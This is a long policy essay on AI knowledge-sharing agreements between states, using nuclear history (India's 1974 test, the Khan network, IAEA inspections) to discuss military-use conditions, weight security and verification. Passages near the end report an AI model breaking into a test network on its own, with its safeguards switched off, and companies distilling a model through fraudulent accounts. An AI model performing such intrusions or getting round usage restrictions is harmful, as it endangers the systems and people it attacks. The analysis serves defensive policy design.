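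Both suppliers relied on brief peaceful-use clauses. *CANDU or CANDON'T* (Bratt, 1998) describes the Canadian safeguard as a simple clause saying that the reactor was for "peaceful purposes only". The American contract limited the heavy water to research into atomic energy and its use for peaceful purposes. Neither text specified whether an explosion could be peaceful. Canada wanted a first foreign customer for its reactors and hoped to keep India from turning to the Soviet Union. One Canadian official later admitted that "we knew that reactor was naked", but the commercial staff kept warning that India would get what it wanted elsewhere.

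The ambiguity mattered because peaceful nuclear explosions were a respectable idea at the time. American and Soviet engineers were studying nuclear charges for digging canals and reaching oil and gas. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. A nuclear device for moving earth is physically almost the same as a bomb, so under India's reading the clause allowed it to develop nearly everything a weapon needs.

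The suppliers saw the problem years before the test. Canadian inspectors who visited the reactor in June 1968 found data that suggested India was heading towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). In 1970 the State Department told India in writing that the United States would not regard any explosive made with plutonium from CIRUS as a peaceful use. Around the same time, India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In February 1972 American intelligence analysts expected India to claim that a "peaceful" device was consistent with its agreements, according to an assessment in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The suppliers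 stated their interpretation of "peaceful" in these warnings, but India had never agreed to it, and the reactor was already running.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the desert in Rajasthan and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from fuel used in CIRUS. In a cable written that day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), the American diplomat Schneider recalled the heavy-water contract and the 1970 warning and added that the Indians "do not agree with our interpretation of the agreement". Schneider had also reviewed India's public statements on nuclear policy and found no deception in them. The cable cites a 1972 opinion by Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

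India's reading was convenient, but the text did not clearly rule it out. An AI agreement that limited B to "peaceful" or "defensive" use would lead to the same dispute, since most armies call their work defensive. A should list the forbidden uses and have B sign the list before the transfer, because a clarification sent afterwards would not bind B.

### How the suppliers tightened their terms

In December 1974, Canada removed the ambiguity in its item conditions by requiring binding assurances that a customer would not use Canadian supplies for any explosive. Two years later, the foreign minister, Don Jamieson, explained in a speech reproduced in IAEA's *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977) that this policy covered only Canadian supplies, so a customer could still build a bomb with another supplier's help or on its own. From then on, Canada would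 sign new contracts only with nuclear-weapon states and with countries that had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or accepted international safeguards on their entire nuclear programme. It would also end shipments to any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device.

By Bratt's figures, the new policy immediately cost Canada more than C$22 million in cancelled exports to India and Pakistan. In 1979 it also cost Canada a reactor contract in Argentina, which went to a West German firm. Jamieson told parliament that Canada was prepared to accept the commercial consequences and hoped that other suppliers would follow.

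The main nuclear exporters tightened their rules slowly after the Indian test. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to it and published common guidelines in 1978. The guidelines were meant to keep transfers from being used in explosives or in plants that inspectors could not visit, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *The History of the NSG*. The United States passed a law that year imposing a condition on the recipient's whole nuclear programme, but the group did not adopt such a condition until 1992. In 1993 it amended its guidelines to require safeguards on all of a non-nuclear state's current and future nuclear activities before any significant new supply, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The requirement still stands, and VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) lists it alongside rules on physical protection and re-export.

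Programme conditions worked on some countries. Italy, Japan and South Korea had put off ratifying the NPT but did so within about two years of India's nuclear test. O'Mahoney (2020) attributes this partly to American and Canadian threats to withhold nuclear technology and materials. All three countries depended on imports and were friendly with the suppliers.

India resisted demands to restrict its nuclear facilities to peaceful use. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* recounts that in 1976 India accepted a costly delay to its second reactor at Rajasthan rather than meet Canada's demand for peaceful use of its other facilities. In the early 1980s it left a finished reactor in Madras idle for two years because importing heavy water would have meant restricting the reactor to peaceful use. When Canada cut off fuel and equipment after India's nuclear test, the Soviet Union filled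 the gap.

The United States changed course in 2005, when President George W. Bush announced that he would work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India. India had tested weapons again in 1998 and still had not signed the NPT, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains. Canada later resumed exports too. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, India now gives assurances that each Canadian export will be used peacefully, and international inspectors visit the Indian facilities that receive the exports. Canada has therefore gone back to item conditions for India, though with far better checks than in 1956.

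### How civil help could pay for weapons

Even if B complies fully with an item condition, its army could still benefit through the budget. Suppose B spends 60 a year on civil AI and 40 on military AI. With A's model and methods, B's hospitals and grid operator can do the same work for 30. If B keeps its total at 100, it can now spend 70 on military AI, a rise of 75 percent. An inspector looking for diversion would find none, because the army never used A's model.

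Economists call resources fungible when their owner can switch them from one use to another. The argument that item conditions cannot stop military investment assumes that the help saves B resources and that the army gets those resources and can use them.

The help saves B money only if it replaces something that B would have paid for anyway. If B could never have afforded to develop such a model, its hospitals gain a new service but B saves nothing. Civil spending might even rise, since B must buy chips and electricity to run the model. In the example, B was already spending 60 on the same work, so the whole 30 is a saving. This assumption fits a country with a large AI programme of its own much better than a poor one.

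Military spending would rise to 70 only if the army received the whole saving. Hospitals will compete for the money, and the finance ministry may prefer schools or lower taxes. If B kept dividing its AI money 60 to 40, the army would receive 12 of the 30 and military spending would rise to 52, which is still an increase of 30 percent.

Whether the army can use the saving depends on what it lacks. Extra money does little for an army that is short of engineers if there are none to hire. The same issue was central to a long dispute about India's uranium.

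### The dispute over India's uranium

Critics of Bush's plan argued that imported fuel for India's civil reactors would free Indian uranium for bombs. *Atoms for War?* (Tellis, 2006) quotes one of them, Joseph Cirincione, who warned that India could go from making six to ten bombs a year to making several dozen. K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, recommended using imported fuel in the way the critics feared. In a passage quoted by Countercurrents, he wrote that India should class as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported uranium and "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapons-grade plutonium production".

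Tellis, who defended the plan, replied that uranium supply did not limit India's arsenal. India had about 78,000 tonnes in the ground, and all its reactors together would need at most about 36,000 tonnes over their remaining lives, even if eight reactors outside international safeguards each used a quarter of their cores to make weapons material. Tellis blamed India's shortage at the time on a lack of mines and mills, which India was already correcting. India was also separating only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, far less than it could, so it did not seem to want the largest possible arsenal.

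The two sides disagreed partly about timing. Reactors could not use uranium that was still in the ground, so imports could relieve a real shortage until the new mines opened. Over a longer period, Tellis's argument looks stronger. One critic put India's arsenal in 2006 at 50 to 100 weapons. By January 2026 it had about 190, according to a SIPRI estimate reported in ThePrint's *Small spike in India nuclear stockpile* (2026). The average increase was roughly five to seven weapons a year, close to the old rate and far below several dozen a year. This suggests that a government's intentions can matter more than the resources it has to spare. It does not prove that the imports freed nothing, since India may have had the material for more bombs and chosen not to build them.

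Tellis also made a more general objection based on the NPT, which forbids its nuclear-armed members to assist other states' weapons programmes "in any way". If freed resources counted as assistance, Tellis argued, all trade with India would be illegal, including oil sales, because every gain from trade frees something that a weapons programme could use. This is a persuasive reading of the treaty, but as a guide to policy it ignores differences of degree. Imported uranium directly replaces Indian uranium, while imported oil helps a weapons programme only indirectly. Shared AI knowledge is closer to uranium, because it saves the same chips and engineers that a military AI programme needs.

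### Whether chips and staff move as easily as money

Money moves fastest. A finance ministry can transfer it at the next budget, or sooner if parliament is not paying attention.

Chips can switch to military work almost as quickly. A data centre that trained a hospital model last week can train a military one this week without any change to the hardware. The army will usually want a separate, secure network for secret data, and building one takes time. The export licence for B's chips may also restrict military use. Where neither obstacle applies, the army can use the computing time that the hospitals save.

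Skilled staff take longer to move to military work. An engineer needs a security clearance, which may take months, and many countries would refuse one to a foreigner. Some engineers won't work for an army at any salary. Someone who has spent five years on medical scans would also have to learn about radar or drones. If salaries make up 10 of the 30 that B saves and only a fifth of the engineers move in the first year, the army gains engineers whose salaries total 2, and perhaps some money that it struggles to spend.

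Yet staff could be the most valuable resource that A's help frees. If B has only 200 engineers who can train a large model and its army badly wants 50 of them, a shared model that lets the hospitals manage with fewer engineers could help the army more than a large grant would. The engineers who move to the army would also bring what they learned from A. A could forbid them to use its unpublished methods but not their general skill, as with engineers who go abroad.

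So B's military spending would probably rise by less than the 30 in the example, though the army could still gain something that conditions on the shared items don't cover. A can reduce this effect by choosing what to share. Help with services that B would not otherwise have provided, such as reading scans in villages without a doctor, frees few resources. But if A's help replaces B's own model-building team, it frees the people and machines that B's army is most likely to want.

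### Spending ceilings, declared budgets and separate laboratories

A could instead ask for a programme condition. The nuclear version is hard to copy because it sets the permitted amount at zero. A non-nuclear state that accepts the NPT gives up nuclear weapons altogether, so it has no lawful weapons programme that could use the freed resources. Few states with an army would give up military AI altogether, so A would have to negotiate how much of it B may have.

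A spending ceiling would address the example most directly. If B promised to hold military AI spending at 40, it could spend the saving on anything except the army's AI. But A and B would have to agree on what counts as military AI spending. A guided missile contains AI, for example, and B might book its whole cost under missiles. Falling prices would also weaken the ceiling. If the cost of a given ability halves in a year, the same 40 buys twice as much. A ceiling on the army's chips would avoid some of these problems, because inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but it would miss gains from better methods. B would also need a way out if a hostile neighbour armed quickly. The agreement could let B exceed the ceiling after six months' notice, and let A stop sending updates once B gave notice.

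Congress considered something like a ceiling for India. In June 2006, National Review (2006) expected some members to propose that India stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, and others to propose limits on India's military use of its own uranium. Tellis thought an agreement to end India's production for weapons was never possible. This seems right, since India had already refused much smaller demands in 1976.

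Declaring its budget would be a lighter obligation for B. Each year it would report its spending on military AI and how many chips and engineers its army has. B could still raise its spending from 40 to 70, but A would see the rise and could decide whether to keep helping. However, B could hide spending under other headings, and an honest report would show C where B's forces are weak. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientists who see this trade-off as an important obstacle to arms control generally, since the openness that reassures one side can also expose the other. B might agree to report confidentially to A alone if it trusted A to keep the reports from C.

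Requiring separate laboratories is more practical. B would use A's knowledge only in civil laboratories with their own staff, machines and networks, and engineers would have to wait a set period, such as two years, before moving to military work. India accepted a form of separation in 2006, when it agreed to place 14 of its reactors under international safeguards and kept eight heavy-water reactors outside them. Separation makes diversion harder and slows the movement of staff and chips, but it doesn't stop B from spending the money it saves on its army. India's critics raised a similar objection, that once imported fuel supplied the safeguarded reactors, India could use the others to make more material for bombs. Separation would also burden a small country with only one good AI team, because it would have to choose whether that team worked for its hospitals or its army.

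A should choose which of these to demand based on how much its help is worth to B. If the shared model saves B 1 out of 100, a broad item condition and separate laboratories should be enough. If it saves 30, A has good reason to ask for declared budgets as well, and for a ceiling if B is preparing for war. A will get a ceiling only if B badly wants the model and has no other source for it. Even then the effect is uncertain. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that scholars still disagree about whether sharing peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint has slowed or hastened the spread of weapons.

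### When the supplier's own army uses the model

B's government may reasonably ask why its army should do without a model that A's army uses. Khlaaf and her co-authors describe American companies that were offering the Pentagon the same kind of general model they sold to the public. If A's forces plan operations with the model, a promise to use it only for civilian purposes leaves B permanently weaker than its supplier, and B may also suspect that A intends this.

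Trager offers a reply when discussing autonomous weapons. Powerful states rarely accept limits on their own power, so a universal ban may not be achievable. A rule that lets a few states keep the technology gives them a reason to stop others from acquiring it, and those few can offer security guarantees to the states that go without. The NPT works roughly like this. Under a similar arrangement, B's army would do without the model, and A would promise to help defend B.

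The reply is good enough for an item condition, because B gives up only what it would not have had without A and can still build or buy a military model elsewhere. It is weaker for a programme condition, because B would also give up things it could do alone. B would have to value A's guarantee more than the weapons, and a state that has seen A change its export rules twice in two years may not. The guarantee also does not help B if B fears A.

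A could strengthen its case by accepting some limits itself. When members of Congress considered asking India to stop making material for bombs, the United States, Russia, France and Britain had already announced that they had stopped. India could still object that they had stopped only after building large stocks, but they were not asking for something they refused to do. A could promise not to use the shared model, or anything it learned from B's hospitals and grid, against B. It could also follow any ban on a particular use that it asks B to accept, such as use in weapons that choose their own targets.

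## The duty to protect shared knowledge from theft

B could keep its promises about onward transfer and military use and still have the weights stolen, so A will also want B to promise to protect them. This promise is harder to word than the others, because whether the weights are stolen depends partly on how capable C's hackers are and how badly C wants the model.

### A result, reasonable care or a named standard

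B could promise that nobody will steal the weights. Any theft would then be a breach, so A would not have to judge B's security. But B would have to pay for a loss even if it did nothing wrong, as an insurer does. B would want something in return for that risk, and would have a strong reason to hide a theft. A and B could also disagree about whose copy the thieves took, since A holds the same file.

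B could instead promise reasonable care. After a theft, a panel would decide whether B had done what a sensible holder would have done. This duty adapts to new threats without an amendment and doesn't punish B for bad luck. But A and B may have different kinds of holder in mind. Guarding the model as well as patient records would be good security by a hospital's standards, but far too little for a model that can find faults in a power grid.

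A named standard is a published level of protection or list of measures. B knows in advance what to buy, and an inspector can check B's servers against the list before anything goes wrong. But lists go out of date, and B may do only what the list requires.

A should probably ask for a named standard, reasonable care in whatever the standard leaves open, and prompt notice of incidents. Notice lets A warn grid operators to repair the faults the model can find, though it won't bring the weights back. The European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive offers a possible timetable. Operators of important services must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month.

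Such deadlines start only when the holder notices a breach, so B must also keep logs and monitor them. In April 2026, contractors at some of Anthropic's data vendors gained unauthorised access to its restricted Mythos Preview model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, the contractors had access for roughly two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

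### What governments promise about classified information

Governments have long exchanged secrets under written agreements. The 2007 agreement between the United States and Japan on classified military information is typical. The recipient must give the information protection "substantially equivalent" to the supplier's. Without the supplier's approval, the recipient may not pass the information to a third country or use it for another purpose, so the agreement contains all three promises A wants. The recipient must also report any loss or possible loss immediately, investigate it, and explain how it will prevent another. Security officials from each side may visit the other to see how it handles the information. Under American arms law, a foreign buyer must similarly agree to protect a weapon about as well as the US government does.

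Meeting such a standard can require new laws. In 2013 Japan passed a secrecy act with prison terms of up to ten years for leaks, partly to reassure the allies that share intelligence with it.

A promise of equivalent protection works fairly well for classified documents because both governments already have security clearances, approved safes and marked files, and can match their secrecy levels in a table. But the shared model belongs to a company in A, which decides for itself how to protect it. Under the same promise, B can be careless if the company is careless, and must keep up at the company's pace if it later spends far more on security. A and B therefore need a standard that does not depend on how the company protects the model.

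### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels, each by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | What it should stop | Examples of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Most moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers |
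| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, on the few targets they want most |

RAND describes the top level more cautiously than the others. A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attackers that level covers, while one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. Even level 5 therefore does not justify a promise to prevent theft.

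The levels suit an agreement because A and B can start by asking who wants the weights. If C badly wants them and has one of the world's best spy services, level 3 is too low by definition.

The leading AI companies' security appears to be broadly equivalent to level 3, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, though a few of Anthropic's controls come closer to level 4. Anthropic's own statements are consistent with this estimate. In May 2025 it said its new security measures protected weights against non-state attackers. In its August 2026 report, it says those measures do not cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, and that no leading developer can yet stop them. In its safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic hopes to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights but gives no assurance about future attackers.

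The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, companies will probably not reach security level 5 before AI can automate AI research. The task force wants American laboratories to be able to switch to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach level 5.

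These are companies' own statements and outsiders' estimates, and the true level may be lower in places. RAND's level 2 benchmark already requires holders to keep weights only on servers, yet according to *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, some developers still had weights on researchers' laptops. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, but the public version blacks out the caveats on six of them. The redactions are a sensible precaution against thieves, but they prevent outsiders from checking the claim.

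B could fairly object if A demanded level 5 security from B's hospitals while A's own company was at level 3. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments on weight security in 11 company policies, and B might ask why its duty should be stricter than theirs. A could answer that B's copy adds to the risk A already runs. If A expects C to try hard to steal the weights, A can help B reach level 4, accept that the weights may leak, or offer hosted access instead of sharing the weights.

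### Protecting a file, an idea and a person's skill

Weights are the easiest kind of AI knowledge to guard, because they are one large file that a holder can keep on a few servers. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to the weights, and B could take both measures too.

A training method may exist in code, documents, messages and several people's heads at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to such methods, drawing on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away by accident.

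RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so that a spy on the staff can reach only one. At level 5, nobody may work in two of the top compartments, and staff face travel restrictions and possibly housing on the site. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits justify the drawbacks. The drawbacks would be especially large for a small country, because its few good researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

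Stolen weights give C a working model at once, while a stolen method helps C only if it has the chips, data and engineers to train its own models. The gain from a stolen method can still be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year of progress would help a rival that was a year behind roughly as much as tripling its computing power.

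B may therefore need different security levels for different items. RAND gives the example of an organisation that pursues level 4 for its weights but keeps its methods at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. A should judge for itself what level each item it shares needs, and send its most valuable methods only if a small team in B can use them without telling everyone else.

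The know-how of skilled staff is harder still to protect, since B cannot lock it away or forbid engineers to change jobs. B can vet staff before they start, record which secrets each has seen, and remind them of their obligations when they leave. Good pay and interesting work may protect know-how better than any of these measures. B's duty for know-how should be to take certain steps, without promising that the skill will stay in B.

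### A. Q. Khan and the weakest holder

In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, under which they developed gas centrifuges together. These machines enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The enriched uranium can fuel reactors or, if enriched further, be used in bombs. The three states' joint company, Urenco, had a plant in the Dutch town of Almelo.

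In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. He had only a low-level clearance but visited Urenco's plant at Almelo soon after he started. In the autumn of 1974, a few months after India's nuclear test, he spent about two weeks there translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. Around the same time he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help build a bomb. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned the firm, which took little notice. In 1975 the Dutch authorities had Khan moved to less sensitive work, and that December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of companies that supplied the parts.

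Pakistan used what Khan took to build its enrichment programme, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan was also supplying other countries, and his network's customers eventually included Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

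This was theft under the definitions used here, because Khan's employer had not agreed to it. The documents he translated were German, so West Germany lost a design through a subcontractor that answered to another government. Good security at Almelo would not have been enough as long as a less careful firm could send its employee inside. The warnings came early enough to help, but nobody with the power to act took them seriously in time.

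B's duty should therefore extend to every contractor that handles A's knowledge, and A should know who they are. B should also give employees a way to report suspicions to someone other than their manager. AI companies have a similar weakness today. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors vetted these people, often poorly. They could use the models but not access the weights, whereas a contractor who maintains B's servers might be able to do both.

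### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each holder of the weights has a 3 percent chance of losing them to a thief in any year. This figure is only an illustration, because there are too few known thefts to estimate the real one. A single holder would then have a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.97⁵) of losing the weights within five years. If ten holders face independent risks, the chance that at least one loses them in that time is 78 percent (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). Because C needs only one copy, A should worry about the second figure.

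A also holds the weights, so it faces the 14 percent risk even if it shares them with no one. Sharing them with B alone raises the total risk to 26 percent.

The risks may not be independent. All ten holders might use the same security software, and one fault in it could expose them all on the same day.

| Holders | Source of each holder's yearly 3 percent | Chance of at least one theft in five years |
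|---|---|---|
| One | Its own weaknesses | 14 percent |
| Ten | Entirely separate weaknesses | 78 percent |
| Ten | About 1 point shared by all, 2 points separate | 65 percent |
| Ten | One weakness shared by all | 14 percent |

If the ten holders share a single weakness, either all of them lose the weights or none do, so a theft is no more likely than with one holder. But A should not make its partners buy identical software for this reason, because each holder's own risk would still be 3 percent.

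The effect is reversed when A divides a secret. Suppose ten separate teams each hold one part of a training method, and a thief needs every part to use it. The chance that all ten lose their parts within five years is close to zero if their risks are independent, but 14 percent if they share one weakness. Compartments protect a method much better if they don't all depend on the same systems and administrators.

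Holders also differ in how well they protect the weights. If nine holders each have a 1 percent yearly risk of theft and the tenth has a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 36 percent among the nine and 41 percent for the tenth alone. Removing the tenth holder would therefore reduce A's risk more than removing the other nine. The difference would be larger if thieves looked for the easiest target.

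### Teaching the recipient to protect

A supplier can also help a holder with weak security improve it. American nuclear laboratories did this with Russia and China in the 1990s, partly out of fear that thieves or terrorists would obtain nuclear material.

Under an agreement that ran from 1994 to 2005, American and Russian scientists worked together on the safety and security of warheads. One project helped the Russians build an automated system to track the location and condition of their weapons. The Americans could not reveal how their own equipment worked, but they could tell the Russians when an idea would not work. This approach succeeded because many of the scientists already knew one another from earlier projects.

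In China the exchange dealt mainly with nuclear material. At workshops in Beijing in 1997 and 1998, American specialists explained how to design protection for a storage site and where to place cameras, alarms and measuring instruments. The two sides then set up a model storage site at a Beijing institute. The Americans supplied cameras, metal detectors, locks and a barcode system, while the Chinese provided the building, the fencing and instruments for measuring the material. Chinese scientists could apply the lessons at their real sites without showing the Americans those sites. Officials approved the topics in advance, checked the Chinese participants' backgrounds and briefed the American scientists on how to handle sensitive questions.

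The United States did not share everything. Chinese scientists asked for help with an old type of electronic lock that prevents unauthorised use of a warhead. The Americans never gave that help, apparently in part because they were unsure how to explain such locks without revealing too much about their own weapons.

The exchange with China ended after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox alleged in 1999 that China had stolen American nuclear secrets, and that lax security in such exchanges had made the theft easier. Outside experts later found many of the committee's claims weak or wrong, but nobody revived the programme. China's storage is thought to have improved somewhat but still to lack much of a modern system, because the equipment was expensive and the help stopped.

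A could offer B similar help protecting its model weights. Much of this would be less sensitive than help with nuclear locks, since RAND already publishes its benchmarks for each security level. A could train B's security staff, test B's systems and pay for equipment without making the model any more capable. The main danger is that B's defences would resemble A's, so a thief who learned about B's would also learn something about A's. A should therefore teach general designs and let B choose the details. A should also agree with B in advance on what each side may ask, because a spying scandal could end the cooperation even if no secrets had leaked.

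### When thieves use AI too

Protection that is adequate this year may not be adequate next year. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that specialists had reviewed the network for security and that it had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

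The test was easier than a real theft would be, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But C would not need to get past the safeguards if it had a comparable model of its own, and many hospital networks are probably weaker than the one AISI built. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. B's standard should at least require someone to watch the servers day and night, since nobody was watching the simulated network.

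AI also makes RAND's classes of attacker harder to tell apart. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes operations that included an attack-tool workshop run by Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. If criminals can now do what only states could do in 2024, measures that met level 3 then may no longer meet it. An agreement should therefore name the attackers that B must be able to stop and have specialists test B's defences every year against current tools. If the yearly risk stayed at 3 percent, a single holder's risk over five years would be 14 percent. If it doubled each year, from 3 percent in the first year to 48 percent in the fifth, the five-year risk would be 68 percent.

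Two incidents in October 2026 show that the leading companies have trouble guarding against both insiders and outsiders. Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. In the same month, the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights or source code, and said that Cathedral had overstated the risk. These accounts suggest that the companies protect their weights better than their offices and business systems. A's weights may therefore be safer than its methods, which people discuss in meetings and messages.

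### Copying a model through its answers

A thief can also use distillation to gain some of a model's abilities without accessing its file. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*.

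Whether this is theft depends on how A and B define the knowledge. The companies took no weights, and customers may normally keep the answers they pay for. But the companies allegedly used false accounts to get around Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions, so Anthropic had not agreed to what they took. An AI agreement should treat distillation by outsiders as a security incident that B must try to prevent and must report. It should deal separately with derived models that B makes itself.

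If B offers the shared model to customers, it would have to look for patterns across accounts, not just limit each customer's questions. The accounts in Anthropic's case averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which a busy office could easily reach. B could also make each answer less useful for training, as Anthropic does by showing users summaries of some of the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on such answers improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

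Anthropic also expects that blocking distillation will make the weights a more attractive target, because thieves will have fewer cheap alternatives. B should therefore protect its servers better before it tightens the checks on its customers.

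## Methods for checking compliance

A has to find out whether B is keeping its promises. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for more than fifty years, and most proposals for checking AI agreements borrow from them. Some of their methods carry over well, but others depend on properties of uranium that computer files don't have.

### How nuclear inspectors work

Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. IAEA inspectors then visit those sites to check the declaration. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that much of this work is simple. Inspectors count containers, tip them to judge their weight, measure radiation and send some samples to a laboratory. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If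 the inspectors find only 85, the operator has to explain the missing 5.

Nuclear inspectors can't measure everything on every visit, so they put some material in containers with tamper-evident seals and install cameras. If a seal is intact, the last measurement still holds. Serial numbers on fuel assemblies make it harder to replace a real one with a dummy. Inspectors also compare the building with its declared floor plan, and they make some visits at short notice so the operator has little time to hide anything.

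None of this helps if the state has a secret plant. The IAEA looks for secret plants using tips from national intelligence agencies, satellite images and public information. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit nearly any location and wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up particles of nuclear material. The IAEA gained these powers after its older system repeatedly missed undeclared sites and Iraq nearly developed a weapon despite inspections. Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system, though few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under it.

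Inspectors cannot account for knowledge in this way. If a spy copies the weights from a hospital server in B, the file is still on the server, so nothing is missing. A seal can show that nobody has opened a spare drive, but B cannot seal the copies that matter most, because its doctors use the model every day. Serial numbers don't help either, because copies of a file are identical. Copying also leaves no particles for inspectors to pick up with a cloth. Inspectors have even less to measure when the knowledge is a training method or an engineer's skill.

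Declarations, surprise visits, cameras, interviews, intelligence and exit monitoring can also be used to check compliance with AI controls. The United States and the Soviet Union each posted 30 monitors outside certain of the other's missile assembly plants. The monitors stayed out of the plants but examined every outgoing object big enough to contain a banned missile. Inspectors could also monitor the exits of a data centre, though they would have to watch the cables as well as the doors.

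### Visits to foreign users

Suppliers of arms and dual-use goods rely mainly on end-use checks, in which an official visits the foreign user or makes inquiries about an exported item. The United States has three such programmes.

| Programme | What it covers | Recent activity | Bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern (State Department) | Arms that companies export | More than 390 checks begun in 82 countries in fiscal 2025 | 27 percent of more than 350 closed cases |
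| Golden Sentry (Pentagon) | Arms that the US government transfers | Spot checks every quarter and yearly inventories of the most sensitive items | 158 possible violations on file in February 2025 |
| End-use checks (Commerce Department) | Dual-use goods, software and technology | 1,840 checks completed in 73 countries in fiscal 2025 | 6 percent unfavourable and 14 percent unverified among checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 |

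Blue Lantern officials can check a buyer before the department grants a licence, before the goods leave, or after they arrive. *Defense export checks find continued problems*, a law firm summary, reports that more than a third of cases were unfavourable in fiscal 2024. The share later fell to 27 percent, but the fall is hard to interpret because officials choose cases partly with a watch list of about 295,000 names, so the cases don't represent arms buyers in general. An unfavourable result also doesn't prove that a buyer broke a promise. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* lists the main reasons for the unfavourable results in 2025. Somebody refused to cooperate in 55 cases, officials could not confirm the order or delivery in 20, and they could not confirm that the foreign company existed in 9, while insecure storage accounted for only 5.

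Golden Sentry depends on buyers consenting in advance. According to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program*, recipients must allow American representatives to observe how they use the weapons. Embassy staff check the serial numbers and storage of the most sensitive items every year. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. Another noticed markings on vehicles that suggested the army had given them to an unauthorised unit.

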